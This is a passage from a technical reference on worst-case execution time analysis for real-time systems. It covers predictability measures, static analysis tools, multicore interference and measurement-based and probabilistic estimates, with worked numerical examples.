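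These rules make the pipeline monotonic, meaning that if one pipeline state is no further ahead than another, it will still be no further ahead after the next cycle. Suppose two runs of the same instructions are identical except that one has a hit where the other has a miss. Immediately afterwards, the run with the miss is no further ahead. Because the pipeline is monotonic, this remains true in every later cycle, so the run with the miss cannot finish first. The tool can therefore safely assume a miss whenever it is uncertain, without also following the hit.

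On SIC, the sequence from the amplification example still takes 19 cycles if A misses, but it takes 17 instead of 14 if A hits, so the miss now adds exactly 2 cycles. Overall, SIC is about 6 to 7 percent slower than a conventional pipelined processor.

Rouizi and colleagues tested the design by comparing more than 21 million pairs of runs of five-instruction programs, which took eight days. They found no case in which a hit led to a longer total time, and they proved that none can occur on SIC when two runs differ in a single hit or miss. Some amplification remains, however. In one of their examples, an instruction miss lasts 2 cycles longer than a hit but delays the end by 4, because the fetch first has to wait for earlier data accesses. Hahn and Reineke's method still gives a safe bound here, but it allows 15 extra cycles when 4 would be enough.

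### Predictability as a ratio of times

*A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence* (Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm, 2011) proposed a general form for definitions of predictability. A definition should state which property to predict, what is uncertain, and how to measure the quality of the prediction. For execution time, the input and the initial hardware state are uncertain, and the measure is the ratio of the shortest time to the longest.

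Let T(q, i) be the execution time with initial hardware state q and input i. If Q is the set of possible states and I the set of possible inputs, the predictability of the program is

Pr = min T(q₁, i₁) / T(q₂, i₂), over all q₁, q₂ in Q and i₁, i₂ in I.

This equals the best-case execution time divided by the WCET. A value of 1 means that every run takes the same time, and values near 0 mean that times vary enormously. State-induced predictability compares only runs with the same input:

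Pr_state = min T(q₁, i) / T(q₂, i), over all q₁, q₂ in Q and i in I.

Input-induced predictability compares only runs that start in the same hardware state:

Pr_input = min T(q, i₁) / T(q, i₂), over all q in Q and i₁, i₂ in I.

Suppose a program has two possible inputs and two possible hardware states, with these execution times in cycles:

| Hardware state | Input 1 (short path) | Input 2 (long path) |
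|---|---|---|
| Cache full | 100 | 160 |
| Cache empty | 200 | 400 |

The shortest time is 100 and the longest is 400, so Pr = 100/400 = 0.25. With the input fixed, the two ratios are 100/200 = 0.5 and 160/400 = 0.4, so Pr_state is the smaller, 0.4. With the state fixed, the ratios are 100/160 = 0.625 and 200/400 = 0.5, so Pr_input = 0.5. If the program followed the same path for every input, the path would no longer affect its execution time, but an empty cache could still slow it down.

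The overall predictability can never exceed either of the other two values, and it can never be lower than their product, here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The lower limit holds because any change from one run to another can take place in two steps, first changing the state and then the input:

T(q₁, i₁) / T(q₂, i₂) = [T(q₁, i₁) / T(q₂, i₁)] × [T(q₂, i₁) / T(q₂, i₂)].

The first factor is at least Pr_state and the second is at least Pr_input, so an engineer who has established both values separately can multiply them to get a guaranteed minimum for the whole.

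Measurements usually give too favourable a value for Pr, because they can miss both the shortest and the longest time.

### Predictability as the tightness of a bound

Other researchers consider a program predictable if an analysis can closely bound its execution time, even if that time varies widely. Thiele and Wilhelm took this view in *Design for Timing Predictability* (2004), where they sought systems with "sharp upper and lower bounds on execution times". Schoeberl's 2009 definition of a time-predictable processor also required a WCET bound close to the real WCET.

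Kirner and Puschner (2010) combine the two views in *Time-Predictable Computing*. They multiply stability, the ratio of the best-case execution time to the WCET, by analysability, which for the worst case is the ratio of the WCET to its bound. An exponent on each factor sets its weight. In the example at the start of this reference, the best case was 2.0 milliseconds, the WCET 5.3 and the bound 6.0, so stability is 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and analysability is 5.3/6.0 = 0.88. With equal weights, their product is 0.33. For a task that only has to meet a deadline, Kirner and Puschner set the weight of stability to zero, which leaves 0.88.

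Grund and colleagues object that a definition based on bounds measures the analysis tool as well as the system. Under such a definition, a better tool would make the same program on the same processor more predictable, even if its execution times stayed the same. Kirner and Puschner accept this consequence. In their view, an engineer cannot predict execution times that no practical method can calculate, however regular those times are.

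The ratio of shortest to longest time does not account for speed. A program that always takes 10 milliseconds scores 1, while one that takes between 1 and 2 milliseconds scores 0.5 but meets every deadline the first can meet. Programmers can raise the score by adding delays to the fast paths. Tightness has the same weakness. Schoeberl and colleagues describe a simple processor without caches that has a bound very close to its WCET but a higher WCET than a less predictable processor.

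Neither measure can usually be calculated, because both require the true WCET. On Patmos, an analysis tool gave a bound of 406 seconds for a shortest-path program, about 300 times the measured time. Schoeberl and colleagues tried other inputs, but none more than doubled the measured time. The bound is probably very loose, but determining how loose would require the true WCET.

They therefore propose comparing the WCET bounds themselves. Their measure, worst-case performance, is the geometric mean of the bounds for a standard set of programs, and a lower value is better. It evaluates the processor, compiler and analysis tool together, so it doesn't show which of them caused a poor result. It is still more useful than a ratio for choosing a complete system that has to meet deadlines, because the bound is the number used in scheduling.

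Their tests also show that making execution time constant can make the worst case slower. Single-path code executes the same sequence of instructions for every input, and on Patmos its execution time can be constant. Of the nine programs for which the technique worked, seven took longer in this form than the worst-case bound for their ordinary version. One image-processing program took 2.5 seconds, against a bound of 1.6 seconds.

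### Measures of jitter that disagree

If a program starts at the same point in every cycle and sends its output as soon as it finishes, variation in its execution time appears directly as output jitter. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) defines output jitter as a range. Other common measures of variation are the standard deviation and the ratio of the longest time to the mean. These three measures can rank programs in different orders.

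In a hypothetical example, program X takes 1 or 2 milliseconds, equally often. Program Y takes 2 milliseconds in 99 runs out of 100 and 4 milliseconds in the other. Program Z takes 9 or 12 milliseconds, equally often.

| Program | Range (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Maximum ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Y | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| Z | 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.14 |

X has the smallest range, Y the smallest standard deviation and Z the smallest ratio. Even when only X and Y are compared, Y is more predictable by standard deviation, but X is more predictable by range and ratio.

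Z has the better ratio because its times are long. Adding a constant 10 milliseconds to every run of X would lower its ratio to 1.04 without changing its range or standard deviation. Running X on a processor twice as fast would halve all its times, and so its range and standard deviation, but leave its ratio unchanged.

The standard deviation barely reflects very rare delays. If Y's long run occurred once in a million runs instead of once in a hundred, its standard deviation would fall from 0.20 to 0.002 milliseconds, but its range would still be 2 milliseconds. A low standard deviation is therefore little assurance that a hard deadline will be met.

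For a control loop, the range is the relevant measure, because the jitter margin limits the difference between the longest and shortest delays. A loop with a jitter margin of 2.5 milliseconds could tolerate the variation of X or Y, but its stability would not be guaranteed with Z, despite Z's low ratio of maximum to mean. That ratio is more useful for estimating how much reserved processor time will go unused. A schedule that reserves the maximum for every run would leave about half of Y's reserved time idle but only an eighth of Z's.

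A measured range also depends on the number of runs, since more runs can widen it but never narrow it. Anyone comparing two published ranges should check that they come from similar numbers of runs.

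## Computing an upper bound by static analysis

Static analysis calculates a WCET bound from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. The calculation covers every input and every starting state of the hardware. Wilhelm and colleagues divide the problem into finding the possible execution paths through the program and finding how long the processor takes to run the instructions on them.

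### Rebuilding the program's structure

An analysis tool first builds a control-flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a sequence of instructions that the processor always enters at the first instruction and leaves at the last. Each edge is a branch, call or return that can lead from one block to another. Every execution of the program follows a path through this graph, but some paths can never be executed.

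Most tools build the graph from the binary, the finished machine code. Compilers rearrange, merge and delete code, so the source text does not show which instructions the processor will execute. The tool decodes the binary and works out where each jump can lead. This is difficult when the program calculates the destination while it runs, as with a call through a function pointer. If the tool cannot find all the destinations, the engineer has to list them.

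### Bounding loops and values

A single loop with no limit on its iterations would make the bound infinite. To find the limits, a value analysis calculates a range that contains every value a register can hold at each point in the program. If a loop counter starts at 0, grows by 1 and must stay below 16, the loop runs at most 16 times. The same range gives the memory addresses the loop can read. It can also show that one side of a branch is never taken.

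The tool uses abstract interpretation, stepping through the program with descriptions that each cover many possible states. Where two paths meet, it merges their descriptions into one that covers both, and it analyses each loop repeatedly until the descriptions stop changing. The result includes every value that can occur, and may include some that never do.

The Hamburg University of Technology's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* notes that aiT, the leading commercial tool, detects loop bounds only for simple loops. The engineer must supply the others, and a wrong bound makes the result meaningless. In *The Platin Multi-Target Worst-Case Analysis Tool* (2024), Maroun, Dengler and colleagues excluded two encryption programs from their tests because the benchmark suite gave invalid loop bounds for them.

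### Classifying memory accesses

The tool then works out which accesses will hit the cache, meaning that their data or instructions are already in it. A cache loads memory in fixed-size pieces called lines. For each point in the program, the tool calculates a "must" set of lines that are in the cache on every path to that point, and a "may" set of lines that are there on at least one path. An access to a line in the must set always hits, and an access to a line outside the may set always misses. All other accesses remain unclassified.

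*Analyse WCET et OTAWA* (Carle, 2023) works through an example in which the cache holds two lines and a new line replaces the least recently used one. The code occupies three lines. Line 1 holds the setup, line 2 the loop test and one branch of the loop body, and line 3 the other branch. When execution reaches the loop test, the cache contains line 1 if execution came from the setup, lines 1 and 2 if it came from the first branch, and lines 2 and 3 if it came from the second. No line is present in all three cases, so the must set is empty. The may set contains all three lines, and the tool cannot classify the access to line 2.

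Analysing the first iteration separately gives a more precise result. Only the first iteration follows the setup. In every later iteration, line 2 is already in the cache, so the access to it always hits. A persistence analysis can also show that line 3 stays in the cache once loaded, because the loop uses only lines 2 and 3 and both fit. The access to line 3 therefore misses at most once, however often the second branch runs.

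### Timing each block

Next, the tool bounds the time each block spends in the pipeline. Carle gives the example of a block of five instructions on a five-stage pipeline, where a memory access takes 1 cycle if it hits the cache and 100 if it misses. Suppose neither the first instruction nor the data it loads is in the cache. The next instructions have to wait for that data, and the last of the five enters the final stage after 207 cycles. If the processor completed each instruction before starting the next, reaching that point would take 222 cycles.

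Three accesses in this block can hit or miss, which gives eight combinations and up to eight different times. The tool can track each time separately or use only the longest. Timing anomalies can prevent it from treating every unclassified access as a miss. Consecutive blocks also overlap in the pipeline, so tools often calculate a time for each pair of connected blocks.

### Finding the longest path

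A loop that runs 16 times and takes one of two branches each time has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible paths. Tools avoid listing them by using implicit path enumeration, which Li and Malik introduced in 1995. This method treats the number of times each block runs as an unknown and finds the values that give the longest total time. This is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and all constraints are linear.

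The following example uses the graph and constraints from Carle's lecture, with invented execution times for the blocks. A program reads the 16 entries of a table. It takes a short branch for each entry below 100 and a long branch for the others.

| Block | Work | Cost (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set up the loop | 10 |
| B | Test whether entries remain | 3 |
| C | Load an entry and compare it with 100 | 25 |
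| D | Short branch | 5 |
| E | Long branch | 40 |
| F | Return | 4 |

The cost of C assumes that the load misses the cache. With a hit, C would take 5 cycles. Let x_A be the number of times block A runs, and so on for the other blocks. Execution enters and leaves each block equally often, which gives these constraints once the counts for the edges are eliminated:

x_A = 1 and x_F = 1

x_B = 1 + x_D + x_E

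x_C = x_D + x_E

x_D + x_E ≤ 16

The second line holds because the program reaches the loop test once from the setup and once after each branch. The last line is the loop bound. The solver maximises the total time,

10 x_A + 3 x_B + 25 x_C + 5 x_D + 40 x_E + 4 x_F.

The maximum occurs at x_B = 17, x_C = 16, x_D = 0 and x_E = 16, which gives a bound of 10 + 51 + 400 + 0 + 640 + 4 = 1,105 cycles.

This solution takes the long branch in every iteration. Suppose the table is fixed and only 4 of its entries are 100 or more. That path is then infeasible, and the engineer can exclude it with the constraint x_E ≤ 4. The new solution takes the long branch 4 times and the short branch 12 times, and the bound falls to 685 cycles.

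The rest of the excess comes from the cache. If each entry takes 4 bytes and a cache line holds 32 bytes, the table fits into two lines, so at most 2 of the 16 loads can miss. The tool can split x_C into at most 2 misses at 25 cycles each and hits at 5 cycles each. This lowers the bound to 405 cycles, the true WCET in this example. The first bound was 2.7 times as high.

### Why bounds are too high

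No tool can find a bound for every program. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that such a tool would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Real-time programs avoid this difficulty because their loops and recursion are limited, but they still have too many inputs and hardware states to examine one by one.

Tools therefore merge states and paths, which discards information. In the example, the constraints did not link the branches to the contents of the table. Nested loops can make the resulting overestimate much larger. A bubble sort of 100 items makes 99 comparisons in its first pass, 98 in its second and so on, for a total of 4,950. If the tool is given only the maximum of 99 comparisons per pass, it must assume 99 × 99 = 9,801, almost twice as many. Maroun and colleagues report a bound of about 640 million cycles for a Fourier transform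 that took 2.5 million when they measured it on Patmos, and they suspect that the cause is nested loops whose iteration counts vary widely. Decision trees have no loops, and the loops in an ordinary neural network layer run a fixed number of times, so this problem should not affect either very much.

Hardware details add to the excess. On the RISC-V chip, some instructions take 2 bytes and others 4, and a 4-byte instruction may straddle two memory words. Fetching such an instruction after a branch can take two loads instead of one, and Platin's bounds allow for this. Platin also has no model of data caches, so it treats every data access as a miss.

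### What the bound assumes

A bound is valid only if the model of the processor is correct. Manufacturers do not always document the timing of their chips, so researchers often have to measure it. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, timed each instruction of a small RISC-V chip, the ESP32-C6, in chains of 100, and worked out by experiment how its cache replaces lines. They do not claim that their models are correct. Their model assigns 347 cycles to a cache miss. If a miss could take 360, a bound would be 13 cycles too low for every miss on the path, and the tool would give no warning.

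The bound also covers only the program itself. According to AbsInt's *Analyzing execution time with aiT*, engineers have to account separately for interrupts, memory refreshes, input and output, timers and other processors. The analysed code must not switch tasks or allocate memory dynamically. The engineer also gives aiT the access times of the chip's memories, and an error in those times would affect the result.

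### Tools and the processors they model

AbsInt, a German company, sells aiT, which analyses binaries. The other tools here are open source. IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, develops OTAWA, a toolbox that also reads binaries and that users can extend with their own analyses. Hahn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) built LLVMTA to test new analysis methods without modelling real chips. *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis* (2025) explains that LLVMTA is part of a compiler and gets the control-flow graph during compilation. Platin and LLTA also work with the compiler, and LLTA compares the compiler's graph with the binary.

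| Tool | Processors it models | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| aiT | Many embedded families, including ARM Cortex-M and Cortex-R, PowerPC, TriCore and LEON | RISC-V only as a prototype; no Cortex-A in its ARM list |
| OTAWA | PowerPC and M68HC in an early version; users can describe others | Each new processor needs a hand-written description |
| LLVMTA | Generic ARM and RISC-V pipelines, including out-of-order ones | No specific chip |
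| Platin | Patmos, two ARM Cortex-M chips, ESP32-C3 (RISC-V), ATmega1284p (AVR) | No data caches or recursion |
| LLTA | ESP32-C6 (RISC-V), MSP430FR5994 | No pipelines |

The details for aiT come from AbsInt's *Supported targets for static WCET analysis* and *aiT for ARM* (2025), and those for the early version of OTAWA come from IRIT. AbsInt also adapted aiT to one family of RISC-V cores in a research project, according to Scale4Edge's *aiT and StackAnalyzer for RISC-V*.

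Most of these are simple processors like those in car electronics and industrial controllers. Static analysis does not cover some processors well, such as the Cortex-A53, a more powerful design common in embedded Linux computers. AbsInt's *Static WCET analysis for ARM* recommends a different product for it, one that relies partly on measurement.

### How far bounds lie above measured times

Maroun et al. and Hölscher et al. compared their tools' bounds with measured times for standard sets of test programs. The table gives the ratio of bound to measured time, with medians calculated from the published per-program results. It leaves out programs for which the tools gave no valid bound.

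| Tool and processor | Programs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platin, Patmos | 41 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 346 |
| Platin, ESP32-C3 | 29 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 427 |
| LLTA, ESP32-C6 | 36 | 1.12 | 2.1 | 367 |

*WASM-WCET* (Seidler, Michelis and colleagues, 2026) cites a geometric mean of 1.36 for aiT on a Cortex-M4 chip. Simple hardware also helps. On the AVR chip, which has no cache, Platin's bound for a program that counts negative numbers was only 6 percent above the measured time.

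These ratios can overstate the error in the bounds, because the measured time may be below the WCET. LLTA's highest ratio, for example, is for a sorting program that Hölscher and colleagues ran five times with the same input. A different input might have taken far longer. Where Platin's bound equalled the measured time on Patmos, giving a ratio of 1.00, that time must be the WCET, provided the model is correct.

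One of the programs with a ratio of 1.00 multiplies matrices, which is also the main operation in a neural network. Its ratio on the ESP32-C3 was 1.77, and LLTA's ratio for a similar program was 1.43. The data cache was off during the Patmos measurements, to match Platin's assumption that every data access misses. With the cache on, the program would probably run faster while the bound stayed the same.

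Bounds can also be too low when part of the program is missing from the analysis. On the MSP430 chip, LLTA could not fully analyse some library routines and marked eight results as unsafe. Five of these were below the measured time, the furthest by a factor of about 1,800. No result that LLTA reported as safe was below the measured time.

### Analysis on the controller itself

Engineers normally run these tools on a workstation before they install the software. Seidler and colleagues moved the last part of the analysis onto the controller. Industrial controllers often stay in use for 25 years or more, and their operators may want to add programs that the manufacturer never saw. If it ran this analysis itself, the controller could reject any new program whose bound is too high for its schedule.

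The controller receives the programs as WebAssembly, a portable format, and runs them in an interpreter that executes one instruction at a time. Each WebAssembly instruction therefore takes many machine instructions. Even reading a constant involves a loop, because the format stores numbers in a variable number of bytes. A conditional branch can involve 16 loops, some of which search through the program for the end of the current block.

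The manufacturer first uses aiT to bound the interpreter's time for each type of instruction. Some of these bounds depend on a quantity n that is unknown until a program is loaded, such as the distance a branch has to search. These bounds are written as formulas, for example 11,158 n + 167,153 nanoseconds. When the controller loads a program, it reads the distances from the code and substitutes them for n. Because the interpreter stores where blocks end, only the first search in a loop is slow, and the controller takes this into account.

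Solving integer linear programs would take too much memory, so the controller uses an older method called the timing schema. It adds the times of consecutive blocks, takes the longer of two branches and multiplies the time of a loop body by the loop bound. For the table-reading program above, this gives the same 1,105 cycles as the first integer program. But it cannot include the constraint x_E ≤ 4, so it could not reduce the bound to 685 cycles.

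Seidler and colleagues tested the method on a 120-megahertz controller with 128 KiB of memory. Each analysis took between 0.2 and 26 milliseconds, whereas transmitting a program typically takes hundreds of milliseconds. Analysing eight of the 43 programs in the main comparison required more memory than the controller had, but seven of those eight were also too large to run on it.

Filling in the actual distances reduced the overestimation by up to 98 percent, for the program *statemate*, whose ratio of bound to measured time fell from 1,933 to 44. Modelling the interpreter's memory of block ends reduced the ratio further, to 9.4. These figures come from an analysis on a PC, because *statemate* was the one program that the controller could run but not analyse. The bounds for several other programs did not improve.

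The final ratios ranged from 1.89 to 4,446, with a median of about 14. The highest was for a bubble sort that took 0.14 seconds when measured but had a bound of about 10 minutes. The study shows that a small controller can calculate bounds quickly, but relying on them would make it reject many programs that are fast enough. The prototype also cannot analyse function calls, so Seidler and colleagues had the compiler copy each function into the code that calls it.

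### The multicore objection

On a multicore chip, a bound also has to allow for interference from the other cores, even if they are usually idle. If three other cores can together delay each of the 16 assumed misses in the table-reading example by up to 60 cycles, the first bound rises from 1,105 to 2,065 cycles.

A shared cache makes static analysis even harder, because another core can evict a program's data at any time. Rapita Systems' *Importance of Worst-Case Execution Time* argues that static bounds tend to be highly pessimistic and that multicore processors are too complex to model accurately. Rapita sells measurement-based tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But AbsInt, which sells a static tool, also offers an alternative for processors that are too unpredictable or too poorly documented for static analysis.

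More precise analysis can rule out some of this interference. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (2026) starts by assuming that every access to the shared cache misses, and calculates when each access can occur. Another core's access can interfere only if it falls between two of the program's accesses to the same cache block.

Designers can also remove interference in the cache by partitioning it, so that each core has its own part and the others cannot evict its data. *SP-IMPact* (2025) presents a framework for assessing how well such fixed partitions work. In the example, partitioning would keep the limit of two misses valid, so waiting for the bus would add at most 120 cycles to the tightest bound, raising it from 405 to 525. However, each program then has less cache, which can slow it down even when the other cores are idle.

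Fixed time slots on the bus also remove the dependence on other cores, but they do not necessarily shorten the wait. With four slots of 20 cycles each, an access that needs a full slot and arrives one cycle after its slot has begun waits 79 cycles, compared with at most 60 if the cores simply take turns. Because the schedule is fixed, however, an analysis can work out when each access may occur and often rule out the longest waits.

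Where the chip offers neither, engineers can use hybrid analysis. Pister, Wegener and Ferdinand describe TimeWeaver, the AbsInt product recommended for the Cortex-A53. It records the timing of instructions on the real chip without slowing the program down, and combines the measured times of short pieces of code in a path analysis. The slowest times for different pieces can come from different runs, so the result can exceed the longest complete run in the tests. It can still be lower than the WCET if some piece never ran at its slowest during the measurements.

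## Measured times, probabilistic estimates and what standards accept

Many engineers estimate the WCET by running the program on the real hardware and timing it. Unlike static analysis, this needs no model of the processor, so it also works on complex or poorly documented chips. But the longest measured time can be lower than the WCET. Engineers therefore add a safety margin, or use statistics to estimate how often a run could take longer than any measured run.

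### Running a timing campaign

A timing campaign is a planned series of measurements. The engineer chooses the inputs, the state of the hardware before each run and the load on the rest of the computer. These choices should cover the slowest conditions that can occur in operation.

Random inputs give good estimates of typical execution times but can easily miss the longest path. If a path through a decision tree has 20 conditions, each equally likely to go either way, a random input follows that path about once in a million runs. Engineers therefore add inputs that force long paths, and use coverage tools to check that the test runs have executed every branch. Even full branch coverage can miss the worst case, because one run may take the slow side of one branch and another run the slow side of a second, without any run taking both.

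The simplest test program calls the evaluator in a loop. After the first few runs, the code and data are in the cache and the processor predicts the branches well. Times measured in this warm state can be far shorter than those in operation, where other programs use the cache between cycles. For cold measurements, the engineer empties the cache before each run. Filling the cache with data that another program has modified can make the run slower still, because the processor may have to write this data back to memory before it can reuse the space. Because of timing anomalies, none of these starting states is certain to be the slowest, so a careful campaign measures from several of them.

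On a multicore chip, engineers also run stress programs on the other cores, typically ones that read or write memory as fast as they can. They time the evaluator alone, then with one stress program, then with more, to see how much interference slows it down. Each shared resource needs its own stress program, because one that saturates the memory bus may barely use the network interface. The clock frequency during testing should match that of the finished system, since many processors slow down to save energy or when they get hot.

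*Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings* (Gustafsson and Ermedahl, 2007) lists in-circuit emulators, logic analysers and oscilloscopes as the timing tools that industry used. To time a program with an oscilloscope, the programmer adds one instruction that switches an output pin on at the start and another that switches it off at the end. Reading the processor's cycle counter is simpler, but both methods add instructions, which can slightly change the timing. Many chips also have tracing hardware that records which branches the program takes and when, with little or no slowdown. A trace shows which part of a slow run took the extra time.

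### Adding a margin

The simplest way to allow for runs slower than those measured is to add a fixed percentage to the longest measured time. Rapita Systems and the Hamburg University of Technology both give 20 percent as an example. The university calls the method "highly unsafe" because nothing guarantees that the tests included the slowest inputs. Rapita presents measurement as more practical for many systems, and the margin as a way to make the estimate less optimistic.

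The slowest measured run of the program in the first section took 4.1 milliseconds, but the program's WCET was 5.3. Adding a 20 percent margin to the measured time gives 4.92 milliseconds, which is still too low. A 30 percent margin would be just enough, but the engineer cannot know this from the measurements.

The error can be much larger when slow runs are rare. Version A of the decision logic in the scheduling example takes 0.9 milliseconds in 59 runs out of 60 and 7 milliseconds in the other. There is a 19 percent chance that 100 independent runs will include no 7-millisecond run. In that case, the engineer would set the limit at 1.08 milliseconds, less than a sixth of the WCET.

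A margin is easier to defend when the engineer knows which path is longest and has measured it, because the margin then only has to cover differences in the hardware state. Margins are therefore better suited to a program that executes the same instructions for every input than to one with many rarely used paths.

### What ten million runs without an overrun can show

Statistics can turn a successful test into a limit on how often overruns occur. Suppose an engineer sets a time limit and measures n runs, none of which exceeds it. If the runs are independent and each has a probability p of exceeding the limit, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is only 5 percent:

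(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Boniol and colleagues measured ten million runs, which puts the upper limit on the overrun rate at about 3 in 10 million per run. At one run a second, this is about 1 in 1,000 per hour. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. The same upper limit applies if the engineer measures first and then uses the longest observed time as the time limit.

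For large aircraft, certification authorities expect a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the evaluator again runs once a second in flight, showing by testing alone that overruns are that rare would require about 11 trillion runs without an overrun. At one run a second, those tests would take about 340,000 years. If each run takes only a microsecond, a test bench could complete them in about four months, but it would hardly reproduce the variety of conditions in a billion hours of flight.

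The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative. If hardware conditions stay the same for 1,000 runs at a time and determine whether an overrun occurs, ten million runs count as only 10,000 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to 3 in 10,000 per run, or about one overrun an hour. If the test never includes a condition that occurs in flight, the result does not apply to that condition.

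A missed deadline does not always cause a catastrophe, so the permitted rate of overruns can be higher than one per billion hours. In a collision-avoidance system, a late advisory matters only during an encounter, and even then the next advisory may come in time. Designers have to justify the higher rate with an analysis of the whole system.

### Estimating rare times with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from much shorter records. Applied to execution times, it gives a probabilistic WCET (pWCET), an exceedance curve that shows, for each time, the estimated probability that a run takes longer. An engineer can read from it the time that one run in a trillion would exceed. Because the pWCET is an estimate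 from a sample, it is not a WCET bound.

In the block maxima method, the engineer divides the measured runs into blocks of equal size and keeps only the longest time in each. For example, 10,000 runs in blocks of 100 give 100 maxima. The method relies on a theorem named after Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. If the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution, and if the maxima of ever larger blocks settle into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to this family:

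G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ (z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(z) is the probability that the longest time in a block is at most z. The parameters μ and σ set the position and width of the curve. The shape parameter ξ determines the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the longest times. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula takes a limiting form and the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off more slowly, so very long times remain fairly likely.

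The engineer fits the three parameters to the maxima and then converts the result from blocks to single runs. In the far tail, the maximum of a block of 100 runs is about 100 times as likely to exceed a given time as a single run is.

The second method, peaks over threshold, uses every run longer than a chosen threshold u. This makes better use of the data when several of the longest runs fall in the same block. The probability that a run exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

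P(time > u + y) = ζ (1 + ξ y/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the share of runs above the threshold, and σ is the scale for this second formula. For ξ = 0, this becomes ζ e^(−y/σ). If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary runs that do not belong to the tail. If it is too high, too few runs remain for a reliable fit.

In an invented example, 1,000 runs out of 100,000 take longer than 3.5 milliseconds, so ζ = 0.01. The fitted σ is 0.1 milliseconds. The table shows how the estimates depend on the shape parameter.

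| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in 100,000 runs (ms) | Time exceeded once in a trillion runs (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

The three curves differ by at most half a millisecond within the range of the measurements, but at a probability of one in a trillion the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. Even with 1,000 runs above the threshold, the fitted shape parameter ξ has a 95 percent uncertainty of about ±0.06. If the best fit is ξ = 0, the one-in-a-trillion time could therefore lie between about 4.7 and 8.5 milliseconds, before allowing for error in σ.

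Engineers compare the fitted curve with the measured times, in a plot or with a statistical test. This can reveal a poor fit in the measured range, but it cannot confirm the curve at probabilities far below 1/n.

### A test on two neural networks

*Statistical Analysis of WCET Estimation on DNNs* (Rakesh Kumar, 2018) applied extreme value theory to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two neural networks that classify images. The program first shrinks each image to 227 × 227 pixels, and then the network's layers classify it. The original images ranged from 400 × 500 to 4,000 × 4,200 pixels, so the largest had 84 times as many pixels as the smallest. The original size affected the resizing time but not the time for the layers, which always received an input of the same size.

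To handle images of different sizes, Rakesh Kumar estimated a pWCET for resizing one pixel and multiplied it by the number of pixels. The method assumes that resizing time is proportional to image size. If each image also had a fixed start-up time, the time per pixel would be higher for small images than for large ones.

The timed runs used 50,000 images for one network and 100,000 for the other, on a single processor core with hyper-threading, turbo boost and frequency scaling turned off. Hyper-threading lets two programs share one core, and the other two features change the clock speed. Turning them off made the measurements more regular, but the results apply only to a system that also leaves them off and has no interference from other cores.

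Rakesh Kumar first checked whether one extreme time tended to follow another. The measure of this dependence stayed below 0.1, which the thesis treats as showing that the extreme times were independent. Kumar then compared three methods, including block maxima and peaks over threshold. For block maxima, the blocks started at only five runs, although the theorem describes the behaviour of large blocks.

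The third method also uses the longest times, but uses their coefficient of variation to choose how many to include. This coefficient is the standard deviation of the amounts by which the times exceed the threshold, divided by the mean of those amounts, and it equals 1 for an exponential tail. The method requires at least 50 values and fits an exponential tail to them, which overestimates the times if the true tail falls off faster. For CaffeNet's layers, it used the 2,055 longest times.

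According to the thesis, the estimated curves lay above the measured ones for probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10¹⁵. The one exception was the peaks-over-threshold curve for resizing a pixel, which fell below the measurements at 7.5 nanoseconds. But 100,000 runs can test a curve only down to a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so the remaining ten orders of magnitude are extrapolation. The thesis also gives a confidence level of 99 percent for its estimates, but that figure depends on the fitted family of curves still being right far outside the data.

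The experiment shows that engineers can apply these methods to neural networks without much difficulty, but it provides little evidence that the resulting estimates are safe at the probabilities aviation requires.

### The dispute over the method's assumptions

The standard theorem assumes independent runs, but consecutive runs of a program share a cache and often have similar inputs. Rakesh Kumar cites a textbook by Coles and a 2014 study by Santinelli and colleagues, which both allow runs to depend on one another slightly, as long as their overall statistics do not change over time and extreme values do not cluster. Engineers can test for clusters, or keep only the longest time from each cluster.

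The requirement that all runs follow the same distribution is harder to meet. Manau, Vilardell and colleagues (2025) point out that complex hardware and software can produce a mixture of distributions, one for each operating condition. Suppose a program enters a slow mode once in a million runs. A sample of 10,000 runs has about a 1 percent chance of including that mode. If it doesn't, the sample may pass every statistical test, and the fitted curve will describe only the normal mode.

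Execution times are whole numbers of clock cycles, and a program with few paths may have only a handful of different times. If the longest is common enough to occur in every large block, all the block maxima are equal and there is no tail to fit. The engineer may then already have observed the longest time that the test conditions can produce, and extrapolation adds nothing.

The most serious disagreement is about whether the test conditions are representative. Extreme value theory is applied to the measurements alone, without a model of the computer that produced them. Supporters of measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis (MBPTA) therefore want to change the hardware so that the measurements include its rare delays. They propose forcing components such as the floating-point unit to take their maximum time on every operation during tests. Where this would be too pessimistic, they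 propose making a component's behaviour random, for example by selecting at random which core uses the bus next.

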